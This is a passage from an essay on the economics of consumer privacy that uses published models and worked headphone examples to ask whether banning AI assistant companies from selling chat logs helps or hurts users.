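| Low value | Sale ban | Sale, naive customers | Sale, sophisticated customers | Who gains if the sale is allowed |
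|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $10.00 ($0) | $11.33 ($1.00) | $9.44 ($0) | Naive: the mask shop and people who love only the pillow. Sophisticated: nobody, and the mask shop loses |
| $4.50 | $10.00 ($0) | $11.50 ($0.92) | $12.25 ($2.75) | Naive: the mask shop and people who love only the pillow. Sophisticated: everyone who loves the mask, while the mask shop loses |
| $5.40 | $15.40 ($4.60) | $11.80 ($0.77) | $15.40 ($4.60) | Naive: only the mask shop. Sophisticated: no change for anyone |

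The pillow shop never gains, because the mask shop charges it the full value of the list.

The ban helps naive customers in the last row, but in the first two rows it costs them about a dollar each, because it keeps the pillow at $10 for people who would otherwise have been offered a discount. The effect depends on the price that shops would charge with no information. If that price is already low, a list can only raise it for some customers, but if it is high enough to keep people from buying, a list can get some of them a lower price.

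### Why the shop wants the ban

When customers are sophisticated, the mask shop does better if the law bans it from selling its customer list. With a low value of $4, it earns $90 from masks under a ban and $80 without one. With a low value of $4.50, the figures are $90 and $81. Without a ban, the shop loses mask sales and nobody will pay for its list.

A promise not to sell the list doesn't solve the problem, because the shop in this model cannot commit to keeping its word. Taylor cites Toysmart as evidence that such promises are hard to keep. A later section covers sellers who can commit.

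So a company that lobbies for a ban on selling its own users' data may be sincere, and the ban may still be bad for its customers. In the $4.50 row, the mask shop wants a ban that would cost every mask lover $5.50. With naive customers, the shop opposes the ban in all three rows, including the one where the ban is worth nearly $4 to each customer. A legislator can learn from the shop's position whether it thinks customers are paying attention, but very little about whether the ban is a good idea.

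Johnson, Laskowski and colleagues (2015), in *Caviar and Yachts*, use this as a test. If customers were fully rational, shops would profit from offering strong privacy guarantees. Few shops offer them, which the paper treats as evidence that most customers are not thinking ahead. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a shop might also skip the guarantee because nobody would believe it, and anyone who followed the Character.AI auction would have reason not to.

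The shop's interest in privacy also depends on customers' tastes staying the same. *Consumer Privacy and Serial Monopoly* (Bhaskar and Roketskiy, 2019) studies purchases that change what people want next, as a heavy lunch reduces the appetite for dinner. If the dinner restaurant knows what a customer had for lunch, it can charge exactly what dinner is worth to them. The lunch place then has a reason to sell them too much, because a full customer can skip dinner more easily and will pay extra for that. Keeping lunch private raises consumer surplus, total surplus and the restaurant's profit, but lowers the lunch place's profit. The lunch place would never choose privacy voluntarily, so in this model consumers need the law to get it.

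### One company instead of two

If the mask shop and the pillow shop merged, the company would know who had bought a mask and would price its pillows accordingly, without buying a list. Taylor proves that prices, purchases and surplus would be the same as when two separate shops trade the list.

Because the mask shop makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can charge the pillow shop everything the list is worth and collect all the extra profit the list creates in the pillow market. When it sets the price of masks, it weighs lost mask sales against extra pillow profit, just as an owner of both shops would. Customers therefore face the same prices as they would if one owner ran both shops, and sophisticated customers refuse to buy for the same reason. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* finds the same behavior with a single seller and a single buyer. If the buyer is naive, the seller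 can gain from charging a high first price just for the information, but a strategic buyer with a high value will often reject that price.

This result is a problem for a sale ban, because the ban leaves first-party use lawful and the two shops can get around it by merging. Taylor remarks that a single company selling several goods may find it "practically impossible" to commit not to use its information internally. An assistant company that opened or bought a shop could do everything in the table without breaking the ban.

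Merging could be worse for customers than selling the list. The two are exactly equivalent only if the mask shop gets the list's full value, and Taylor notes that a shop with less bargaining power has less reason to run experimental prices. In the $5.40 row, the mask shop gives up $7.20 to create a list worth $11.40, so it needs to collect at least 63% of that value. If it expected to split the value evenly with the pillow shop, it would leave its price at $5.40 and no one would be harmed. A merged company keeps the whole $11.40, so it raises the price. In that case, a ban that led the shops to merge would leave customers worse off than if the shops had kept bargaining over lists.

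### Less tidy customers

Taylor assumes that customers place one of only two values on a good. Real customers vary more than that, and some of Taylor's sharper results depend on the assumption. Johnson and colleagues let values vary continuously and make the two goods perfectly correlated, so that someone who would pay a lot for caviar would also pay a lot for a yacht. Suppose values for each of two goods are spread evenly from $0 to $10. Under a ban, both shops charge $5. Without the ban, if customers are naive, the first shop charges $5.71, and the second charges $5.71 to people on the list and $2.86 to the rest. Consumer surplus falls from $2.50 to $2.24 per customer, although total surplus rises from $7.50 to $7.96.

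If customers are sophisticated, the first shop has to cut its price to $3 to get enough of them to buy. Consumer surplus rises to $3.25 and total surplus to $7.75, while the shops' joint profit falls from $5 to $4.50, so the shops would still like a ban. But the list is no longer worthless. By Johnson and colleagues' formulas, it sells for about 80 cents per customer, slightly more than the 77 cents it fetches when customers are naive. Sophisticated customers make it expensive for a shop to collect the information, but they don't necessarily make the information worthless.

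Customers do even better if they can choose how the seller classifies them. In *Strategy-proof Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination* (2026), buyers can switch between groups before the seller sets a price for each group. The seller earns exactly what it would have earned from a uniform price, and no buyer pays more than that price. This is an ideal version of what sophisticated customers try to do, and it requires switching to be easy.

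Legislating is hard because sophisticated and naive customers shop in the same place. *Revealing Transactions Data to Third Parties* (Baye and Sappington, 2019) models several merchants on an online platform that can share every customer's transactions with all of them. Sharing helps sophisticated customers, because a merchant has to offer them a discount before they will reveal that they can afford its product. It harms naive customers, who reveal this without getting a discount. The best policy for one group is the worst for the other, and asking for consent doesn't solve the problem, since an opt-in rule can hurt sophisticated customers.

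### Do people behave like this?

Buyers do hold back when they can easily see that their purchases affect later prices. In *Bargaining with Algorithms*, Porat repeatedly offered people a $10 gift card at a price that an algorithm set from their earlier decisions. To lower the price in later rounds, they skipped purchases they would otherwise have made. There was some evidence that they missed worthwhile purchases as a result, as in the $4 row.

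Bó, Chen and Hakimov (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy*, made the connection between people's answers and their price harder to see for some participants. They sold Americans a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning £5, and told them that a statistical model would use their survey answers to set their price. Some people answered questions about risk, including investments and insurance. Others rated film genres, and these ratings also predict attitudes to gambling, but less obviously. Anyone could pay to hide their answers and get an anonymous price instead.

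People in the risk group gamed the survey. Their answers to 7 of the 10 questions differed from those of an earlier group who had nothing at stake, and the model gave them lower prices. People in the film group changed their answers to only 2 questions, and the changes did not lower the model's estimate of what they would pay. They also bought privacy less often, and more of them passed it up when it would have saved them money. They knew their answers would set the price and had every reason to try to lower it, but most failed because they couldn't see how a liking for horror films was related to what they would pay for a lottery ticket.

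### From a customer list to a chat log

A chat log is more like the film survey than like Taylor's list. The mask shop's customer can hide a taste for pillows by refusing to buy a mask. The management consultant who wants headphones has told the assistant about flights, clients and a budget, and perhaps last month about a kitchen renovation. Any of it could help a shop guess what the consultant would pay, and a later section covers how well. Leaving out the $300 budget may not be enough to prevent this, and the consultant would find it hard to know what else to leave out.

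This makes it harder to be sophisticated, because a user may know that the company sells logs without knowing which sentence will raise the price of a suitcase. *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (Liberty Street Economics, 2022), by Alessandro Bonatti and Gonzalo Cisternas, describes a model in which firms score people on their past purchases and set prices by the score. People who understand the system may benefit if they can see their score, but those who can't see it can do worse than people who never think about the system. They keep cutting back on purchases, but they can't tell when a price is unusually high, so firms risk less by raising it. Users of an assistant are in this position, since nobody shows them what a headphone shop concluded from their chats.

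In Taylor's model, a customer who refuses a $10 mask worth $10 to them loses nothing, so even a small chance of a pillow discount can tempt them to refuse. The consultant who hides the flights, however, immediately gets worse advice about headphones, for a possible saving later at a shop that may never buy the log. Most people would choose the better advice. Bó and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by Hillenbrand and Hippel, in which some people accepted a product that suited them less for the chance of a lower price, but those people knew that the seller was using their searches to set prices.

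Taylor acknowledges that the model leaves out the benefit customers get when a shop uses their data to recommend things. *Data Markets with Privacy-Conscious Consumers*, by Argenziano and Bonatti, includes a similar benefit. In their model, a customer buys from one firm, and a second firm sees the purchase and then chooses the price and quality of what it offers. If customers expect the second firm mainly to adjust its price, they buy less from the first firm to look less keen, as Taylor's customers do. If they expect it mainly to improve quality for its keenest customers, they buy more to look keener. Uncertainty about which kind of firm will get their data pushes them towards buying more, because the gain from looking keen to a firm that offers a lot of quality is larger than the loss from looking keen to one that only raises prices.

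People talking to an assistant mostly want to be understood, so they may well tell it more than they would if they thought only about prices. Whether they should depends on how the buyer of the log uses it. A later section covers a model in which the same disclosure both improves the recommendation and raises the price.

The mask shop's price rise doesn't apply directly to assistants, which are usually free or charge a flat fee. An assistant company that wanted a more valuable log could get it more cheaply by having the assistant ask questions. When someone is shopping for headphones, the assistant has good reason to ask about their budget. It has less reason to ask about their household's income, but a headphone shop would pay for the answer. Customers in Taylor's model can at least see the higher price and refuse it, whereas a user can't easily tell which of an assistant's questions are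 meant to benefit someone else.

### The scores for a ban

In Taylor's model everyone shops at both stores, so assistant users and consumers in general get the same score. Both scores depend on the low value, which no regulator will know. As a rough workaround, we can treat every low value between $3.33 and $6.67 as equally likely, since the pillow shop would ignore the list outside that range. On that assumption, a ban makes naive customers about 17 cents better off on average and lowers total surplus by about 11 cents. The ban usually costs them less than about a dollar, but it saves them about $4 in the narrow band where it prevents an experimental price. With sophisticated customers, a ban costs consumers about 60 cents on average and lowers total surplus by about 44 cents.

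These are small amounts on goods worth up to $20 together, and a different spread of values could reverse the signs for naive customers. The naive figures are the better guide, since most assistant users are probably closer to naive and even those who aren't would find a chat log hard to doctor. On those figures, a ban is slightly better if only consumers count and slightly worse if shops count too. Neither figure includes any harm other than price. Among people who have told an assistant about a lump or a debt as well as about headphones, very little of that other harm would be enough to make up 11 cents.

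## A first seller that designs its product knowing the data may be passed on

In Taylor's model the mask shop could change only its price. An assistant company can also split its service into free and paid versions, publish a privacy policy, and decide what a user's choice of version will reveal to anyone else. *On the Optimality of Privacy in Sequential Contracting* (Calzolari and Pavan, 2006) studies a seller with this much control whose customers can rely on its promises. Under three conditions, the seller would keep all its information secret, even if another company offered the data's full value. If assistant companies meet those conditions, a sale ban forbids only sales they wouldn't make anyway.

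### Why a seller might keep quiet

The first seller offers a menu. Each option states what the customer gets, the price, and what the seller will tell a second seller. The customer knows all this before choosing, and the seller learns about the customer only from the choice. The second seller then makes its own offer.

Say an assistant company has 100 users, 60 consultants and 40 teachers. Its paid plan costs nothing to provide and is worth $150 more than the free version to a consultant, but only $10 more to a teacher. A headphone shop pays $80 for a pair that is worth $300 to a consultant and $200 to a teacher. Neither company can tell consultants from teachers. With no information about its customers, the shop charges $300 and makes a profit of $13,200 from the consultants, because selling to everyone at $200 would make only $12,000. The assistant company charges $150 for the plan and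 earns $9,000.

The company could gain from disclosure in two ways. It could sell the shop a list of who bought the plan, which is worth $4,800 to the shop because it could offer the 40 teachers a $200 price without giving the consultants a discount. Or it could charge consultants for a chance at a discount. If it gives the shop a mixed list of all the teachers and 48 of the consultants, the shop earns $10,560 from the list whether it charges $200 or $300, so it is willing to charge $200. Each consultant then has an 80% chance of saving $100, and the company might hope to add that $80 to the price of the plan.

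The company knows who the consultants are only because they buy the plan. If users of the free version get cheap headphones, a consultant can stay on the free version and be sure of saving $100. To keep selling plans, the company has to leave each consultant at least $100 better off, as extra rent for revealing that they are consultants.

| What the company tells the shop | Price of the plan | Revenue from plans | Most the shop would pay | Company's total |
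|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $150 | $9,000 | $0 | $9,000 |
| Who bought the plan | $50 | $3,000 | $4,800 | $7,800 |
| The mixed list | $130 | $7,800 | $0 | $7,800 |

Calzolari and Pavan prove that the rent always costs at least as much as disclosure brings in. If the shop pays nothing for the information, the change in the company's profit per user is

share of keen users × discount × (chance that a keen user gets it − chance that a reluctant user gets it).

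The shop gives discounts only to groups with enough reluctant users, so the bracket can't be positive. On the mixed list it comes to 0.6 × $100 × (0.8 − 1), a loss of $12 per user.

If the shop pays full value, the company in effect faces the same decision as the shop. Getting headphones to the teachers adds $4,800 of profit but gives up $6,000 in rent to the consultants. The shop turned down the same trade when it had no information and set its price at $300.

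Sharing either list would leave each consultant $100 better off, and the 40 teachers would get headphones. The company shares neither list because it would have to pay for these gains. A ban therefore changes nothing.

### When the company has a stake in the shop's sales

The example meets all three conditions that Calzolari and Pavan set. The company has no stake in how much the shop sells. People who would pay more for the plan would also pay more for headphones. And how much someone wants headphones doesn't depend on whether they have the plan, which economists call separable preferences. If any of these conditions fails, the company in some cases strictly prefers to disclose, even if the shop pays nothing.

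The headphones' manufacturer could pay the assistant company a commission on every pair the shop sells. The mixed list costs the company $1,200 and leads the shop to sell 40 more pairs, so the company gains from using it if the commission is above $30 a pair. At $40, the company gains $400 and each consultant gains $100 on average, while the teachers and the shop are no worse off. This is a Pareto improvement, and a ban that counted the commission as payment for the list would block it.

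A stake can also give the company a reason to act against its users' interests. If it sells its own earbuds, it gains when the shop's headphones cost more. If the shop would otherwise charge everyone the low price, the company may disclose just enough information to raise that price. Calzolari and Pavan find that this always makes users worse off.

### When the keenest users want something else

Suppose instead that the plan is for lesson planning, worth $150 to a teacher and $10 to a consultant. A consultant who bought it to pass for a teacher would lose $140 to get a $100 discount. So the company no longer has to compensate consultants for revealing themselves. It can sell them a membership with an 80% chance of a place on the discount list, for up to $80 each, and collect $4,800. Nobody is worse off, but the company keeps the entire gain.

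If the company would otherwise have priced the plan low enough for everyone, disclosure lets it take back part of what the teachers would have gained from the low price, and total surplus falls.

*Data Trade and Consumer Privacy* (Gu, 2026) studies a case closer to an assistant, in which a music service can sell what it learns about its listeners to a headphone seller. Listeners who misreport their tastes get worse recommendations. If tastes differ enough, say between classical and rock, the recommendations become so much worse that listeners tell the truth even when the service sells everything it learns, and selling everything can be its best policy. If tastes are similar, the service sells only part of the information or none. In Gu's model, a ban on selling the data never raises total welfare, and it can lower welfare because the headphone seller then charges everyone the same price,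 which some listeners won't pay. Gu prefers limiting the service's bargaining power over the headphone seller, which reduces how much data the service sells without lowering anyone's surplus.

### When one product changes the value of the other

The plan might translate speech through the user's headphones, so that a good pair is worth $300 to anyone with the plan and $200 to anyone without it. If all 60 consultants buy the plan, the shop charges $300. A company that cannot pass on its customer data earns the most by selling only 54 plans. With so few plan owners, the shop earns more by charging everyone $200, and the company can charge $250 for the plan because its buyers now save $100 on headphones.

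If the company may pass data to the shop, it sells all 60 plans and names 12 of the buyers. The shop charges those 12 people $300 and everyone else $200. The company can charge $230 for a plan because each buyer has an 80% chance of getting the lower price. It earns $13,800, compared with $13,500 under a ban, and the shop earns $1,200 more. Users pay exactly what their purchases are worth to them in both cases, so they neither gain nor lose, but under a ban six consultants go without a plan that costs nothing to provide.

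When the products are substitutes, the company does the reverse and names some of the people who did not buy. Calzolari and Pavan find that disclosure is a Pareto improvement in both cases, unless it leads the company to sell less of its own product, which leaves users worse off.

### When the company can't hide what people buy

Doval and Skreta (2026), in *Purchase History and Product Personalization*, assume that the first firm has no control over the data. The second firm sees every purchase, and the first firm can limit what its rival learns only by changing the products it offers.

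In the model, the first firm sells a product in versions of different quality, and the cost of making a version rises faster than its quality. Each customer has a type θ (theta), and types are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A unit of quality is worth θ to the customer, and θ is also the probability that they place the high value on the second firm's product. The first firm may collect a share of the second firm's profit, which can represent a fee for the data.

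If a single owner could commit to both firms' offers in advance, the keener half of customers would buy, each getting a slightly better version than the next keenest. For an assistant, that would mean a free version for the less keen half and a full range of paid tiers for the rest. Suppose a shop can see which version each customer has, and sells headphones that cost nothing to supply and are worth $300 to some customers and $120 to others. The shop would charge the users of a version $120 if fewer than 40% of them would pay $300. Only a quarter of the free users would pay $300, so they would get the lower price. Keener users would then switch to the free version to get it too.

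The company prevents this by dropping its cheaper paid tiers until 80% of users are on the free version. Exactly 40% of free users would then pay $300, which is just enough for the shop to charge everybody that price. Users in the middle lose the tier they would have bought, and the keenest users pay more for theirs. Under a credible privacy rule, the company would bring back the missing tiers and the price of headphones would not change, so users and the company would gain and the shop would lose nothing. In this case a ban helps even though the shop never uses the data to charge anyone a different price.

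The result is less clear if the shop would charge the low price when it knew nothing. The company may then offer only one or two tiers so that nobody looks especially keen. If it collects a large enough share of the shop's profit, it lets the shop charge keen users more, but has to leave a quality gap below the top tiers. A user of type θ who moves up to those tiers loses an expected discount of θ × Δv, where Δv is the difference between the high and low values of the headphones, and gains θ for each extra unit of quality. Unless the gap is at least Δv units, the keenest users lose the most by moving up. Doval and Skreta find that some users end up with a better version than they would have bought under commitment, so a ban doesn't help everyone in this case.

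### When the data also improves the second product

The second company in the models above uses data only to set prices. In Argenziano and Bonatti (2020), in *Information Revelation and Privacy Protection*, both firms choose a quality as well as a price, and the customer decides how much to buy from each. They sum up each firm in one number, λ, which here describes a firm and not a customer's taste. With b as the value customers put on a unit of the firm's quality,

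λ = (b² − 1) / (2 − b²).

A seller with a positive λ makes a better offer overall to a customer it believes is keen, because the extra quality outweighs the higher price. A seller that competes only on price has a λ of −1/2. The second seller always profits from knowing the customer, but the customer does better with that seller only if its λ is positive.

Customers change what they buy from the first firm to influence the second firm's offer, so the first firm adjusts its own offer too. That adjustment helps the customer if both firms' λ have the same sign. Take a customer who would buy 10 units if they were free. If the first firm sets only a price and keeps the data private, it charges $5 and the customer buys 5 units, for a surplus of $12.50. If it passes the data to another firm that sets only a price, the customer buys less at any given price, so the first firm halves its price. The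 customer then buys 2.5 units, for a surplus of about $15.60. This gain exceeds what customers lose at the second firm as long as their tastes don't differ much (a standard deviation below a quarter of the average).

The two firms together lose from this link, so a company that could promise secrecy would do so, even though its customers would be worse off. But a link to a firm with a very high λ is profitable, and it can hurt customers by leading them to buy far more than they want just to look keen.

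Argenziano and Bonatti use the model to compare privacy rules. With no rule and no way to promise otherwise, the first firm always shares its data. If it has to announce its policy in advance, it shares only when that raises the firms' joint profit. If it also needs the customer's consent, it shares only when both sides gain, so consent is at least as good as a ban for everyone in the model. Requiring the first firm to offer the same terms to people who refuse makes customers worse off, because the firm can no longer reward them for agreeing. A later version, *Data Linkages and Privacy Regulation*, reaches the same conclusions about consent and blanket bans on discriminatory offers.

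An assistant probably has a positive λ, since people choose it for the quality of its answers, while a shop that resells a standard headphone has a negative one. Users would lose from a link between the two, and an assistant company that could commit in advance would mostly avoid it. A tutor or travel agent who used the log to do better work is a more plausible partner, and there a ban could stop a link that everyone wanted. But all the customers in the model are sophisticated, unlike most people who click through a consent box.

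### Would an assistant company keep its logs private anyway?

An assistant company might prefer to keep chat logs secret from some buyers and sell them to others. Richer people tend to pay more for both assistants and headphones, which favours keeping the logs from a headphone shop. But the company could sell to hundreds of businesses, and people who pay more for assistants would pay less for what some of them sell. The company may also have reasons to share the logs with the headphone shop, since voice features make headphones more valuable and an assistant that earns commission on what its users buy has a stake in the shop's sales.

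A more serious problem is that the company in Calzolari and Pavan's model has to give users a reason to reveal themselves, but a real consultant on the free version tells the assistant about the flights anyway. If users are naive or can't disguise themselves, the company doesn't have to give them anything extra. It can keep charging $150 for the plan and also sell the list for $4,800.

How much this hurts users depends on the mix of consultants and teachers. With 60 consultants, the shop would charge $300 even without the list, so the list costs them nothing. With 50 consultants and 50 teachers, a shop without the list would charge everyone $200. The list then costs the consultants $100 each, and the company can collect the whole $5,000 from the shop. Secrecy also requires that the company be able to commit to it, which Taylor's mask shop could not do. So a ban is redundant only if users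 are alert, can hide what they want, and have good reason to trust the company.

As in Taylor's model, assistant users and consumers in general get the same score. If users are alert and the company keeps its word, a ban scores zero where the three conditions hold. In the examples where those conditions don't all hold, a ban costs users up to $60 each on average and lowers total surplus by $15 to $48 per user. It can also help users, as the examples of the earbud company and the company that scrapped its cheaper tiers show. If users are naive, a ban in the headphone example saves them $0 to $50 each, but it lowers total surplus by up to $48 per user because it keeps the teachers from getting headphones.

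Harms other than price strengthen the case for a ban mainly when users are naive. Alert users who dreaded a stranger reading their chats would pay less for a plan that allowed it, so the company would bear much of that harm and sell fewer logs. Naive users would pay the same whether or not the plan allowed it, so they would bear the harm themselves.

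## When the same disclosure improves the recommendation and raises the price

People who tell an assistant more get better advice, but the details that help it recommend the right headphones also show how much they want them. Ichihashi (2020) models this trade-off in *Online Privacy and Information Disclosure by Consumers* and finds that a rule keeping customers' data out of prices can lead them to disclose more, raise prices for everyone and leave customers worse off, which should worry supporters of a sale ban.

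Ichihashi explains the idea with a car dealer in *When online sellers use different prices for different consumers* (2020), a short piece for general readers. A buyer who talks freely sees the right car, but the salesperson then knows how much the buyer likes it and won't offer a discount. A buyer who says little might get a discount on a car that suits them less. Under a no-haggle policy, which Tesla and Toyota have used, buyers can say anything without affecting their own price. The dealer can also charge more, because each buyer sees a car they really want.

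### One shop and two kinds of headphones

In the model, a single seller has several products, and a customer wants at most one of them but doesn't yet know how much they would like each. The customer decides in advance how much the seller will learn about their tastes, as people do when they accept or refuse cookies. The seller then recommends one product, and the customer looks at it and decides whether to buy it. They can't buy any other product, an assumption that represents a catalogue too big to search. Ichihashi compares a seller who sets prices after seeing the data with one who must set them beforehand and can use the data only to recommend a product.

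Suppose a shop sells over-ear headphones and earbuds, both of which cost nothing to supply. Each is independently worth $200 to a given customer with probability 0.4, and $100 otherwise. Out of 100 customers, 16 would pay $200 for either kind, 48 would pay $200 for only one kind, and 36 wouldn't pay $200 for either. The recommendation matters only to the 48. Its accuracy, the chance that the shop picks the right kind for them, is 50% if they reveal nothing and 100% if they reveal everything.

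If the shop charges $100, all 100 customers buy and it earns $10,000. If it charges $200, only people whose recommended headphones are worth $200 to them buy. These buyers are 16 customers plus the accurately matched share of the 48, so the higher price earns more once there are more than 50 of them, which happens when accuracy exceeds about 71%.

When the shop can base its price on the data, the customer therefore reveals just enough to give the shop 71% accuracy. Half the customers get headphones worth $200, and all of them pay $100. At 71% the shop is indifferent between the two prices, and Ichihashi assumes it picks the lower one. When the shop can't base its price on the data, revealing more never raises a customer's own price, so each customer reveals everything. The shop expects this and sets the price at $200 from the start.

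| | Accuracy | Price | Customer's average gain | Shop's average profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reveals nothing | 50% | $100 | $40 | $100 | $140 |
| Price can respond to the data | 71% | $100 | $50 | $100 | $150 |
| Price can't respond to the data | 100% | $200 | $0 | $128 | $128 |

The 100% in the last row depends on an assumption about ties. At $200, a customer gains nothing from either kind, so Ichihashi assumes that they do what is best for the shop. Without that assumption the shop might earn less, but the price would still be $200, because at $100 everyone would want a perfect recommendation and the shop would then raise the price.

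The shop earns $28 more per customer if it can promise not to use data in its prices. Ichihashi suggests this is one reason personalised pricing seems less common than the technology would allow (a later section covers the evidence). The same result could also explain why people who say they worry about privacy share so much with shops, since no individual loses anything by sharing.

### Other people's disclosure

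Ichihashi compares the result to a tragedy of the commons, in which each herder adds cows to a shared pasture until the grass is gone. If a shop charges everyone the same price, one customer's disclosure barely changes that price, but all customers' disclosures together do.

In the headphone example, suppose some customers reveal everything and the rest reveal nothing. Once more than about 42% reveal everything, the shop earns more by charging $200. The customers who reveal nothing then lose the $40 they used to gain on average.

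This complicates the earlier argument that a sale ban would lead wary users to talk more freely and get better help. In the example they do get better help, since the recommended headphones are worth $164 on average instead of $150, but the price rises by $100 and 36 people in 100 stop buying. On average, customers lose $50 each and the shop gains $28 per customer, for a net loss of $22.

Ichihashi's remedy is to limit how much sellers can learn. If no shop could get above 71% accuracy, customers would gain $50 under either pricing rule. A sale ban sets no such limit, because the assistant could still use the whole log for its recommendations.

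### How far the result goes

With more products, total surplus can instead be higher when prices can't respond to data. With three kinds of headphones, each worth $200 with probability 0.4, a perfect recommendation would find a $200 pair for about 78% of customers. Total surplus would then be about $157 if prices couldn't respond, compared with $150 if they could. Customers would still get none of it. Ichihashi proves that as the number of products grows, a seller with fixed prices comes close to creating the largest possible surplus and keeping it all. An assistant that can search every online shop is close to that case.

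The loss to customers depends on what they would pay. Suppose that values for each kind range evenly from $0 to $200 and that customers can reveal only which kind they prefer. Compared with no disclosure, full disclosure raises the shop's best price from $100 to about $115. The better match is worth more than the extra $15, so customers' average gain rises from $25 to about $31. They would reveal everything whether or not prices could respond, so the pricing rule would make no difference. The loss in the $100-or-$200 example is large because the price jumps there.

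Customers do better if they can reveal other facts, such as that they wouldn't pay more than a certain amount. Ichihashi proves that fixed prices then leave customers strictly worse off, provided that a shop with no data would charge more than the lowest value any customer might have. The result holds for nearly all distributions with a finite number of possible values.

All of these results assume that customers control their data and understand how it affects prices. Ichihashi writes in an article for general readers that if sellers could collect data without consent, they would collect as much as possible and tailor their prices to it. Naive users of an assistant whose logs are for sale are in roughly that position. Their logs may show both which headphones they want and what they would pay, so a shop could recommend the right pair and charge exactly what it is worth to them, leaving them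 no gain. Under a ban they would still gain nothing in the $100-or-$200 example, but they would gain about $31 each when values are spread evenly. So in this model a ban never hurts naive users and never helps sophisticated ones.

Ichihashi also considers letting the shop buy the data from the customer. If prices can respond to data, the shop can offer $50 for full access, just enough to replace the gain the customer gives up. It then recommends the best pair every time, charges exactly what that pair is worth, and keeps $114 after the payment. Total surplus is $164, the most these two products can produce, and nobody is worse off than when the customer held back. The important difference from an assistant company selling its logs is that the customer can refuse, so the shop has to pay them.

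### Being vague on purpose

Ichihashi's customer sets a privacy level before knowing which product they want, but someone typing a request to an assistant often already has a fairly good idea. *Privacy, Personalization, and Price Discrimination* (Hidir and Vellodi, 2021) studies a buyer who knows what they would pay for each of a seller's products and chooses what to tell the seller, who then tailors both the product and the price.

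Of the disclosures buyers would make voluntarily, somewhat vague ones serve them best. Buyers sort themselves into groups wide enough to keep prices low but narrow enough for the seller to offer something relevant. The management consultant might ask for "over-ear headphones for travel" and leave out the long flights and the $300. Hidir and Vellodi apply this to a shopping platform deciding how detailed its search tool should be. An assistant is a very detailed search tool because it asks follow-up questions. If the company sells the log, the shop gets all the answers, and the consultant's vague first request no longer protects against a higher price.

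Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2020), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, leave out the benefit of better recommendations and still find that disclosure can help. In their model, buyers can prove facts about themselves to a seller, who then sets a price. Suppose a single shop sells headphones that cost it nothing to supply, and the maximum prices buyers would pay are spread evenly from $0 to $200. With no information about individual buyers, the shop charges $100.

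If buyers can reveal only everything or nothing, disclosure never helps them. Anyone who would pay more than the price for anonymous buyers stays anonymous, so the anonymous group is full of keen buyers and its price can't fall below $100. Anyone who reveals their value is charged all of it. Buyers do much worse if the shop assumes that anyone who stays anonymous would pay $200, because then everyone reveals their value and the shop takes the whole surplus.

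Buyers do better on average when they can prove that the most they would pay lies in a certain range. Those who would pay between $100 and $200 prove that and pay $100, as before. Those between $50 and $100 prove that and pay $50, those between $25 and $50 pay $25, and so on, so everyone buys. The average buyer's gain rises from $25 to about $33, and the shop's average profit rises from $50 to about $67. No buyer is worse off, so this is a Pareto improvement.

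Most privacy settings let users share everything or nothing, and selling a log shares nearly everything. An assistant could instead share a range, for example by confirming to a shop that a user's budget is between $50 and $100 without passing on the conversation. A sale ban need not prevent this if the user asks for it and the shop doesn't pay the assistant. But Ali and colleagues stress that the equilibrium in which buyers disclose ranges is one of several, so buyers would need some way to coordinate on it.

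### Competing sellers

Competition makes a much bigger difference. Suppose two brands of headphones sit at opposite ends of a scale of taste, with buyers spread evenly between them. A buyer at one end would get $100 less enjoyment from the far brand than from the near one, and a buyer in the middle would get $50 less from either brand than from their ideal pair. Everyone buys one pair, and neither brand has any costs. The example is from Ali and colleagues, with dollar amounts added. If the brands know nothing about individual buyers, both charge $100.

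Now let buyers reveal their taste to one brand and hide it from the other. A buyer who strongly prefers brand A reveals this to brand B alone, which cuts its price to zero because it can win this buyer only with a very low price. Brand A doesn't know exactly how strong the buyer's preference is, but it knows that B's price is zero, so it charges $50. Buyers nearer the middle reveal their taste to both brands and pay less than $50.

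The table compares this with the outcome when an assistant company sells logs that show each buyer's taste. The row for a single informed brand assumes the brand sees its rival's public price before making its offers, as the informed sellers do in *The Source of Data Value*.

| Who learns each buyer's taste | Average price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Neither brand, as under a sale ban | $100 | $100 |
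| Only one brand | $69 | $150 |
| Both brands | $50 | $100 |
| Whichever brand each buyer chooses to tell | $37.50 | $50 |

Here the average price is highest under a sale ban. Without the ban, even naive users, who reveal everything to both brands, pay half as much. A brand that knows a buyer prefers its rival loses nothing by offering that buyer a big discount, and the rival has to lower its price in response.

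The brands would prefer the ban. Each earns an average of $50 per buyer when neither has the data and $25 when both do. But each wants the data whatever the other does, because it earns about $56 if only it has the data and $12.50 if only the other does. The assistant company could therefore charge each brand up to $12.50 per buyer for the log, even though the data halves what they earn from their headphones. *The Source of Data Value* calls such purchases defensive.

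User control can also fail in that model. If there is only one seller, people can refuse to share and still shop anonymously, and they dislike sharing at least a little, then nobody shares. Defensive purchases stop, and the platform can profitably sell only data that doesn't lower sellers' revenue. But the price for anonymous shoppers can still rise in a market where everyone already buys, so the paper recommends capping it at what it would have been without data.

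The two models reach different conclusions because they give buyers different controls. In Ali and colleagues' model, a buyer can disclose information to one brand and withhold it from the other. In *The Source of Data Value*, buyers can only turn a platform's pricing service on or off. An assistant company that sells whole logs to any paying customer gives users neither control.

A log that shows a taste for brand A makes the brands compete for the buyer. But a high income or an urgent need means the same thing to both brands, so a log that shows either one gives neither brand a special reason to offer a discount. Chat logs contain both kinds of information, and the table covers only taste.

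### When the assistant recommends and a shop sets the price

In Ichihashi's main model, one company both recommends products and sets prices. With an AI assistant, the assistant usually recommends and the shops set prices. A sale ban keeps these jobs separate because the assistant can see the log but the shops can't. The shops therefore can't base prices on what an individual user said, as in the last row of Ichihashi's example.

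In Ichihashi's version with separate companies, a platform shows each customer one advertisement, and two advertisers set their own prices and bid for the space. Customers hold back information if advertisers can base prices on how much each customer has revealed, but otherwise they reveal everything and prices go up. The platform collects the advertisers' profits through the auction, so it gains from keeping the data to itself, and customers lose. The result therefore holds when the recommender and the price-setter are different companies, provided the recommender makes its money from sellers. An assistant company in that position might support a sale ban.

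An assistant that makes its money from users could benefit them by deliberately making its recommendations less accurate. In the headphone example, it could learn everything about its users and still recommend the right kind to only 71% of the people who care which they get. If the shop knew this rule, it would keep its price at $100, and users would gain the same $50.

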